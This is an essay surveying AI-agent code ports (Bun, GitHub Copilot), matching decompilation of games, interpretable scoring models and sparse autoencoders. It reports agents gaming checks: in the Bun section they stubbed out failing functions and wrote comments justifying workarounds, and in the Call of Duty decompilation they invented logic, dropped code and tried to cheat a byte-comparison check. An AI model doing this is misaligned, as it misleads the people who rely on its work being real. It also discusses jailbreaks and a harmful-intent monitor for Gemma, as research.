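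None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents removed theirs by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing both within hours.

#### What the tests caught and missed

Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux it had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The agents used the failures as a to-do list. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May, 11 days after he started, once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

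Users still found faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line added a file to a list inside a check that the addition had worked. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of released programs, so the file was never added. This broke live updating of web pages in some projects, although it worked in the developers' own builds.

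In another case, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The rewrite also improved Bun substantially. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test, packaging the same project 2,000 times in a row took 6.7 gigabytes of memory before the rewrite and 0.6 afterwards. Most of the programs he timed ran 2% to 5% faster. Anthropic has shipped the new code inside its programming tool, Claude Code, since 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. But on 8 July, eight weeks after the switch, Bun was still offering the Rust version to the public only as a trial release. The rewrite therefore took 11 days to pass the tests but considerably longer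 to become a finished product.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts code, took a more gradual route when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript to Rust. It did this so that other programs could include the software directly. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), attributes the project to lower costs, since nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), it took about three and a half months, $120,000 in AI costs and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time.

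The team replaced one component at a time in the version customers were already using, and published 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate sets of changes, which the team checked with automated tests and human review. An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript code call the new Rust code.

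GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other languages. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program, although running it inside another program was still optional.

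### Ports and redesigns

Sumner and GitHub both call their projects ports. A port changes a program's language but keeps its design, whereas a redesign changes how the program is organised or what it does. Engineer's Codex argues that ports suit agents well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and that new products are harder because there is often nothing to check them against. For example, no test can settle how an interface should feel.

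Netscape redesigned its browser engine when it rewrote it as Gecko. AI agents might have written the code faster than Netscape's programmers did, but somebody would still have had to decide how the new engine should work, because a faithful port would have kept the old engine's faults.

Bun's port shows the same limit on a smaller scale. The agents copied at least one old mistake from the Zig code, an off-by-one list position that started to cause crashes only under the lower limit on filenames. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner, when he was new to the language, took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve and produced mediocre engineering, although Kelley thought this a healthy way to learn. If Kelley is right about the early code, a port that keeps the design also keeps some of its weaknesses.

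### Who understands the new code

Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one, because the two match almost line for line. He read much of the new code beside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. That is good reason to think his team understands the program about as well as before. They may understand its use of memory better, because the agents had to write down how long each piece of memory should last, which the Zig code often left unstated.

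GitHub's version is harder to be confident about because, as Jovanović points out, no human read all 800,000 lines. The team reviewed the changes, but these averaged about 11,000 lines every working day for 14.5 weeks, far more than a few people can read carefully. Some engineers now release code in languages they don't know at all. In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, Danjou describes moving a command-line tool from Python to Rust, a language he doesn't know. He had sound reasons for wanting Rust, such as faster starts and code that other programs could reuse, but he didn't choose it to make the code easier for him to read.

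These engineers changed languages to get fewer crashes, more speed or easier reuse, all of which they could measure. None of them did it mainly to make a program easier to understand.

### Which of Spolsky's costs have fallen

The time a rewrite takes has fallen the most. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year, so the 11-day rewrite was about 33 times faster. Toub's estimate implies that GitHub's port was roughly four to seven times faster than it would have been for a team without agents. Both comparisons rest on guesses by the people who did the work, but the difference would still be big even if those guesses were far off.

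The cost in money has fallen less. Bun's AI bill was about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Sumner's three engineers would have cost $600,000, a little under four times as much. He says nobody would have paid for that. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one by one, so cheap agents led to a rewrite that would not otherwise have happened.

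Spolsky also warned that a company has nothing new to sell during a rewrite. GitHub avoided this by replacing components in the running product, and Sumner shortened that period to months. Willison (2026) connects the Bun port with Spolsky's warning and thinks coding agents change the trade-offs of a rewrite.

A rewrite can still lose the knowledge hidden in old code. A line-by-line port keeps most of the odd little fixes, even those whose purpose nobody remembers, which answers part of Spolsky's objection. But some fixes depend on how the old language behaves. Bun's Zig code divided certain text into pairs of bytes and silently ignored a leftover byte at the end, whereas the Rust function that replaced it crashed. None of the 1.4 million checks covered that case, and the team learned of it only after the switch. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about rewrites, concedes that agents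 tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

Older organisations have more legacy code and often have fewer tests. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", as part of a plan to replace its C and C++ by 2030. Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. He worries that board members in government and finance will believe it. Sumner's port added just over a million lines in 11 days, so the speed is possible. However, he had written the first version of the program himself and had a thorough test suite that worked in any language, advantages that a bank with a forty-year-old payments system may lack.

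### Matching decompilation

Agents can also start from a compiled program and recover readable source code. This is the closest counterpart in software to explaining a trained network. Programmers can check the result exactly through *matching decompilation*, in which they write new source code, compile it as the original developers did, and compare the output with the original program byte by byte.

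The task is to find source code s such that C(s) = b, where C is the original compiler with its original settings and b is the compiled program. A match means that the new program will behave like the old one on every input, not only those in a test suite, because the two compiled programs are identical.

FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the usual procedure for old console games. Programmers first identify the compiler, then cut the game into pieces of machine code that they can reassemble into an identical copy. They then replace the pieces with C source code, one function at a time. An automatic tool produces a rough draft of each function, and someone adjusts it until the compiled code matches the original bytes. The game works throughout, as in incremental replacement, and the share of matching functions measures progress.

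#### Two snowboarding games

Chris Lewis and volunteers used AI agents to decompile two Nintendo 64 games. They started *Snowboard Kids 2*, which has 2,995 functions, in September 2024. Claude helped raise the matched share from about 25% to 58%, and then progress slowed. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis (2026) wrote in February that the project had stalled at around 75%, perhaps for good. Newer models and expert volunteers brought it to 100% by May.

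Decompiling the first *Snowboard Kids* with AI agents took 84 days, compared with 596 for Lewis's earlier decompilation, and all 2,145 functions match the original. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, Lewis (2026) warns against crediting AI with the whole difference, since he had two more years of experience and the game was smaller. Experts had to step in for about 4.8% of the commits that produced matches. A human team had decompiled a comparable game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days. However, a script that ran a conventional decompiler on 1,830 unmatched functions got only 17 exactly right, so the agents were doing work that older tools could not.

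Lewis found that working out what a function did was usually easier than finding the exact C wording that made a 1990s compiler produce the same bytes. Much of the effort therefore went into matching the bytes and added little to anyone's understanding of the game.

#### Readable code that was wrong

A larger project shows why the check is worth that effort. Maurice Heumann and several others used agents to decompile *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a first-person shooter from 2009. Heumann (2026) says in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game after a month. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very easy to read.

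The code was also wrong. The agents had misidentified types of data, invented some logic and left out other parts they judged unnecessary. They had replaced simple reads from memory with a far slower lookup. A reviewing agent let this through because it accepted the comments the coding agents had written to justify the changes, without checking the original game. Sumner had also seen agents write such comments and told his reviewers to reject them. Heumann's first version was, in the terms used for networks, a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

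Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original bytes. The agents tried to cheat it at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. By October 2026, after three months, the new code included 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann said the game was fully playable, but it had also seemed to work after the first month, so the 83% is the better measure of how much of the code he can trust.

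#### What a perfect match leaves unexplained

Compiling a program usually discards its names and comments, so many different source texts produce the same bytes. The check therefore passes whether a function has a descriptive name or is labelled with a number. For this reason Lewis, quoted in Willison (2025), holds that a good match should also look like something a programmer of the time might have written, which people have to judge for themselves.

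*Snowboard Kids 2* did not fully meet this standard even when it was 100% decompiled. Lewis writes in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that many functions still have tool-generated names, many data structures need tidying, and a few lines exist only to make the compiler produce the right bytes. The copy of the game's code is complete and correct, but someone still needs to work out what parts of it are for.

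## Transparent scoring models in justice, medicine and credit

A bank can replace a credit-scoring model without finding out how the old one worked, because it can test both models on its records of which borrowers repaid their loans. A new scoring model only has to predict what happens, whereas Sumner's agents had to reproduce everything Bun already did. This makes replacement unusually easy for predictions from tables, where each row is a person or a loan and each column is a named variable such as age or income.

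### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for replacing opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she says that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can understand, not opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

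She objects to retrofits mainly because an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a close imitation can use different variables. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation could match its predictions well by using race, which would wrongly suggest that the original used race too.

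Rudin also argues that explanations must be wrong, since a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. Matching decompilation is a counterexample, because it recovers readable source code that is exactly faithful to a program nobody could read before. Her argument is strongest against models that imitate an opaque model's outputs, and weaker against tools that examine a network's internal parts.

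Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions considerably more than choosing a different algorithm did.

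Rudin accepts that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies struggle to make money from a formula anyone can copy. She therefore suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

### COMPAS and a three-rule alternative

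US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole. It uses more than 130 pieces of information to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Long forms also make mistakes more likely. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a much shorter model could do as well. Rudin was one of the team. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

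(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. With about 122 conditions to choose from, there are roughly 1.8 million possible three-rule lists and over 200 million four-rule lists. CORELS saves time by abandoning a partial list once it can prove that no extension of it would beat the best list found so far. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes.

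The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. Seven of the ten lists contained these rules, though not always in this order:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
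2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

| | COMPAS | CORELS rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | More than 130 items | Age, sex and prior offences |
| Who can check the formula | Its owner | Anyone |
| Average accuracy on the ten test sets | 66.0% | 66.5% |
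| Standard deviation | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The half-point difference is well within the variation between test sets, so COMPAS and the rules are about equally accurate. This doesn't show much about complicated models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin suspects it would be readable if its owner published it. Better evidence is that the team tried other methods on the same data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and none was significantly more accurate than the rules.

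All these models are wrong about a third of the time. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on their lists, which don't account for the different harms of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous. Like COMPAS, the rules raise more false alarms about Black defendants than white ones, although they don't use race. A likely reason is easy to find because the rules are visible. They use age and criminal history, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 previous crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Publishing the rules lets people argue about whether those factors should count, but it doesn't make the rules fair.

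### Additive models

A *generalized additive model* can use many more variables than a short rule list and still be readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability, p. Each x is a variable, each f is a curve learned from the data, and b is a baseline. The function g turns p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so the model can add up the contributions from the curves. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

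Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind for pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). About 10.9% of the patients in their data died, giving a baseline of roughly −2.1 in log-odds. Being 86 adds 0.35 and being under 50 subtracts 0.27. If every other term is zero, the risk of death is about 15% for an 86-year-old and 8.5% for a 40-year-old.

An additive model can also include terms for pairs of variables, which people can view as heat maps. The pneumonia model has 46 terms for single variables and 10 for pairs.

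### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s on which patients hospitals should admit and which they could safely treat at home. Neural networks predicted deaths best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

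One readable rule that a program learned from patient data was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below average. But a model that used this pattern to decide admissions could send home patients with asthma, whose lower risk depended on being admitted.

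The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not find out what else the networks had learned that might be dangerous. They chose logistic regression instead and accepted its lower accuracy.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues no longer had to give up accuracy for transparency. On 4,352 test patients, their additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best of the earlier neural networks.

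The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see it because asthma had its own graph. The model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana's team suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

The flaw was easy to edit out because the model adds its terms together, so setting the asthma term to zero leaves the others unchanged. The terms are also centred to average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall. In a dense network, by contrast, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights that also do other things.

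The graph shows that the model treats asthma as protective, but an editor still needs medical knowledge to recognise that this is dangerous and decide what to put in its place. Setting asthma's score to zero makes it neutral, but untreated patients with asthma are at higher risk. The data can't show how much higher because hospitals treated the asthma patients in it.

A model's size also limits how much of it anyone can check. The team's second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784. The researchers showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than going through all the model's graphs.

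### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model from her group won one of the prizes.

She thinks such results are common because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses it to argue that simple models can be accurate. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the *Rashomon set* contains every model with

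L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user is willing to accept.

Representing each model as a point in space, with similar models close together, shows why a large set helps. If every point is within a distance δ of a simple model, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, then the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies inside the ball and is therefore accurate. A set that contains four separate such balls contains at least four simple, accurate models. Rudin gives a version of this argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

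Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Whether someone commits another crime depends on many things that no record contains, so no model can predict it well, and many predict it about equally badly. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts respond to noisy data by limiting themselves to simpler types of model, and that a larger share of those models perform nearly as well as the best of their type.

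The argument depends on both of its assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a case where it fails, in which a complicated function determines every outcome without noise. The argument also shows only that a simple model exists, and finding one can take a difficult search like the one CORELS performs. "Simple" here refers to a mathematical property, such as being a polynomial of lower degree, and a model with that property may still be hard for a person to read.

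### How additive models compare now

Recent benchmarks make it possible to check Rudin's claim on many more tabular datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 of 1,053 datasets and set up a public ranking of models. They tried 200 settings for most of the models and designed many of the searches with the models' developers. This partly addresses Rudin's complaint that researchers exaggerate differences by tuning their own methods more carefully than their rivals'.

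The additive model in the ranking is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft. Its main opaque rivals used to be boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. More recently, researchers have developed *tabular foundation models*, neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, these models use the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing ones without further training.

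The figures below come from the ranking of 99 entries in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, with a random forest with default settings fixed at 1,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines "improvability" as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the model's, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
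|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The foundation models ran with default settings, while the other models were tuned and combine several settings. A model that leads by d points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) against the weaker one. LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98%.

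The margins are smaller than those win rates suggest. Judging roughly from the improvability figures, LightGBM's error is about 4% lower than EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's is about 17% lower. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that EBM is as accurate as XGBoost and random forests. For XGBoost, this is nearly true at default settings, where EBM scores 1,192 and XGBoost 1,209, but tuning helps XGBoost more. EBM beats random forests with or without tuning.

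Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the opaque models that were standard when she made it, but transparent models perform clearly worse than the newest opaque ones. This may be true even in credit, one of her own examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers would default. The advantage can be modest, though. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a TabPFN model averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828.

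Additive models do worst when several variables matter only in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for old people with kidney disease. That risk depends on three variables (drug, age and kidney disease), so curves for single variables and terms for pairs can't represent it fully.

Benchmarks also leave out some of what Rudin values. Because they use fixed datasets, they don't measure how well a readable model helps people find errors. Learning a dangerous pattern can even raise a model's score. The asthma rule made predictions more accurate on patients from the same hospitals, so a model that kept it would probably score higher than one an expert had corrected.

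A readable model may not be easier for its users to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public policy problems that found no trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. The evidence is still limited. Billa et al. (2026) note in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose models and that there are few systematic comparisons of readable ones.

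Foundation models could also help build readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table as input and produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. The network is opaque, but a user can check the curves without understanding how the network produced them, because the predictions depend only on the curves.

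### Pixels and words

All these models start with variables that already mean something. A doctor can judge a curve for age, but a curve for the brightness of the 5,000th pixel in a photograph would be meaningless, since that pixel may show a bird in one picture and sky in the next. Similarly, a text model that added up a separate contribution from each word would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

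A model for images or text therefore has to learn useful features for itself, which neural networks do well. Ji and colleagues point out that decision trees work when people have defined the features in advance, but that ordinary trees can't be trained together with a network that is learning the features. The argument from the Rashomon set is also weaker here. A bird's species is usually identifiable from a clear photograph, so there is less noise, and no simple function of the pixels performs nearly as well as a good network.

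Rudin concedes that images are harder and that using only a few pixels would make no sense. She responds by building the readable part into the network. Her group's prototype networks learn typical parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Concept bottleneck models are similar but use named concepts. Rudin reports that prototype networks were harder to train but about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

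The comparisons with prototypes determine the answer, so these networks pass Gao and colleagues' test of causal necessity. But what counts as similar depends on the ordinary network beneath the prototype layer. A user can see that the network matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's, but not whether the match was based on the colour, the texture or the blurred leaves in the background.

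## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Gemma

The most studied retrofit for an ordinary network is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It is meant to undo superposition by describing the activations with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that one layer's activations for one token form a list of d numbers, x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a list of n numbers, z, where n is much larger than d. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their starting point at OpenAI, the two steps are

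z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_pre and b_enc are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each number in z is a *latent*, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature that a person can name.

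Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant, λ, times the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most latents to zero. The OpenAI team preferred a *top-k* rule, which drops the second term, keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. This let them choose how many latents were active, and it gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents.

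As a small example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for cookery and (0.6, 0.8) for baseball. The encoder uses the same directions with no constants. If a text produces x = (1.3, 1.5), the encoder computes 1.3 for France, 1.5 for cookery and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98 for baseball. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the largest value, which is baseball's. The reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), and the squared error is about 0.02.

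Using France and cookery would reproduce x exactly, but would take two latents. With the first kind of loss and λ = 0.1, that description gives a loss of 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.5) = 0.28, while baseball alone gives 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98, or about 0.22. Training therefore favours baseball. If the text is about French cooking, the sparser description is wrong, but the mistake does not show up in the loss.

A *transcoder* has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it imitates what part of a layer does, whereas an autoencoder describes what the layer holds. Each transformer layer contains a small ordinary network called an MLP. The transcoder receives the MLP's input, x, and learns to produce the MLP's output, so its reconstruction error is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that this helps researchers trace a computation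 because, if they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear and simple to calculate. Some transcoders also have a direct linear path from input to output. This path makes the imitation more accurate, but it is a dense table of weights that carries part of the computation outside the readable latents. Cross-layer transcoders extend the method to several layers at once.

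### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

In June 2024 the OpenAI team reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They trained it for 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through the network. In some experiments, up to 90% of latents stopped activating on any input. Changes to the training method cut this to 7% in the largest autoencoder.

The computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than its number of latents, n. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65. The computation per token also roughly doubles when n doubles, so doubling n multiplies the total by about 2^1.65, or 3.1. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

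To measure how much the latents captured, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction and let the model finish its predictions. Its loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

This figure measures the unexplained remainder at that layer. The activations are x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is what the latents account for and e is everything else. The substitution removes e. If e were only noise, GPT-4 would have predicted just as well without it, so the higher loss means that later layers were using it. A model that could use only x̂ at this layer would have a compute penalty of about tenfold. The penalty can be avoided in practice, because people can study the latents while GPT-4 runs on its original activations.

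Even a tenfold cut in compute raises a model's loss only moderately, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the latents explain a tenth of GPT-4. An older measure compares the rise in loss from using the autoencoder's reconstruction with the rise from setting all the activations at that layer to zero. On that measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, recovering 98.2% of the difference would leave a loss of 2.18, and the model would typically give the correct token about a sixth less probability. OpenAI's Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

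The compute figure understates how much remains unexplained, because it covers a single layer and counts every latent as explained, even one that nobody can name. The team admitted that many latent activations, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning. Automatic descriptions can also be too broad. For example, one latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier method gave a high score to a description covering every "stop".

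More latents might not solve the problem. The curves that best fitted the team's results included some reconstruction error that would remain however large the autoencoder became. The team suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a test of whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some prompts contained a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as one that asked only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used different datasets and ways of disguising intent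 from those in the training examples.

The team compared the latents with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights learned from labelled examples. On the new prompts, the probe had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted those examples and handled similar prompts well, but were clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

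Smith and colleagues had expected a detector limited to a few meaningful features to do better on new prompts, because they thought it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, x̂, alone. Its score was only about 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The part the autoencoder left out therefore contained information that helped the probe detect harmful intent in unfamiliar forms. This loss is more worrying than a small rise in average error, because a safety monitor matters most when somebody tries something new.

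The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed the right concept or whether Gemma represents harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts. Either way, current autoencoders had failed at an important task that a method needing little compute did almost perfectly. Partly because of negative results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. It kept them as one tool among others, mainly for investigating puzzling behaviour.

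### AxBench

One of those negative results came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and to *steer* the models towards them. Steering with an autoencoder means adding a latent's direction to the activations, for example to make the model mention baseball in its answers. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published lists of labelled latents. A language model then wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

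The simplest alternative, difference in means, takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. For steering, a language model rated each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
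|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the detection gap came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this gives up the main convenience of autoencoders, that they need no labelled examples. Detecting concepts from word counts, without using the model's internals, worked about as well, so the detection test was fairly easy. Autoencoders did worse at steering, and choosing latents with examples didn't help.

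In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents to the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When the labels came from several of these sites, the latents steered about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA models, though not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag, so their result shows that some latents steer well, but a typical one may not.

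Their method also adds the reconstruction error, e, back after changing a latent. This avoids the damage that OpenAI measured in GPT-4, but the steered model still depends on e, which nobody has explained.

### Controls with random networks

Autoencoders have too many latents for people to label by hand. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe a latent from texts that activate it strongly, then test whether a model can use the description to pick out other such texts. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not that the network has learned anything worth describing.

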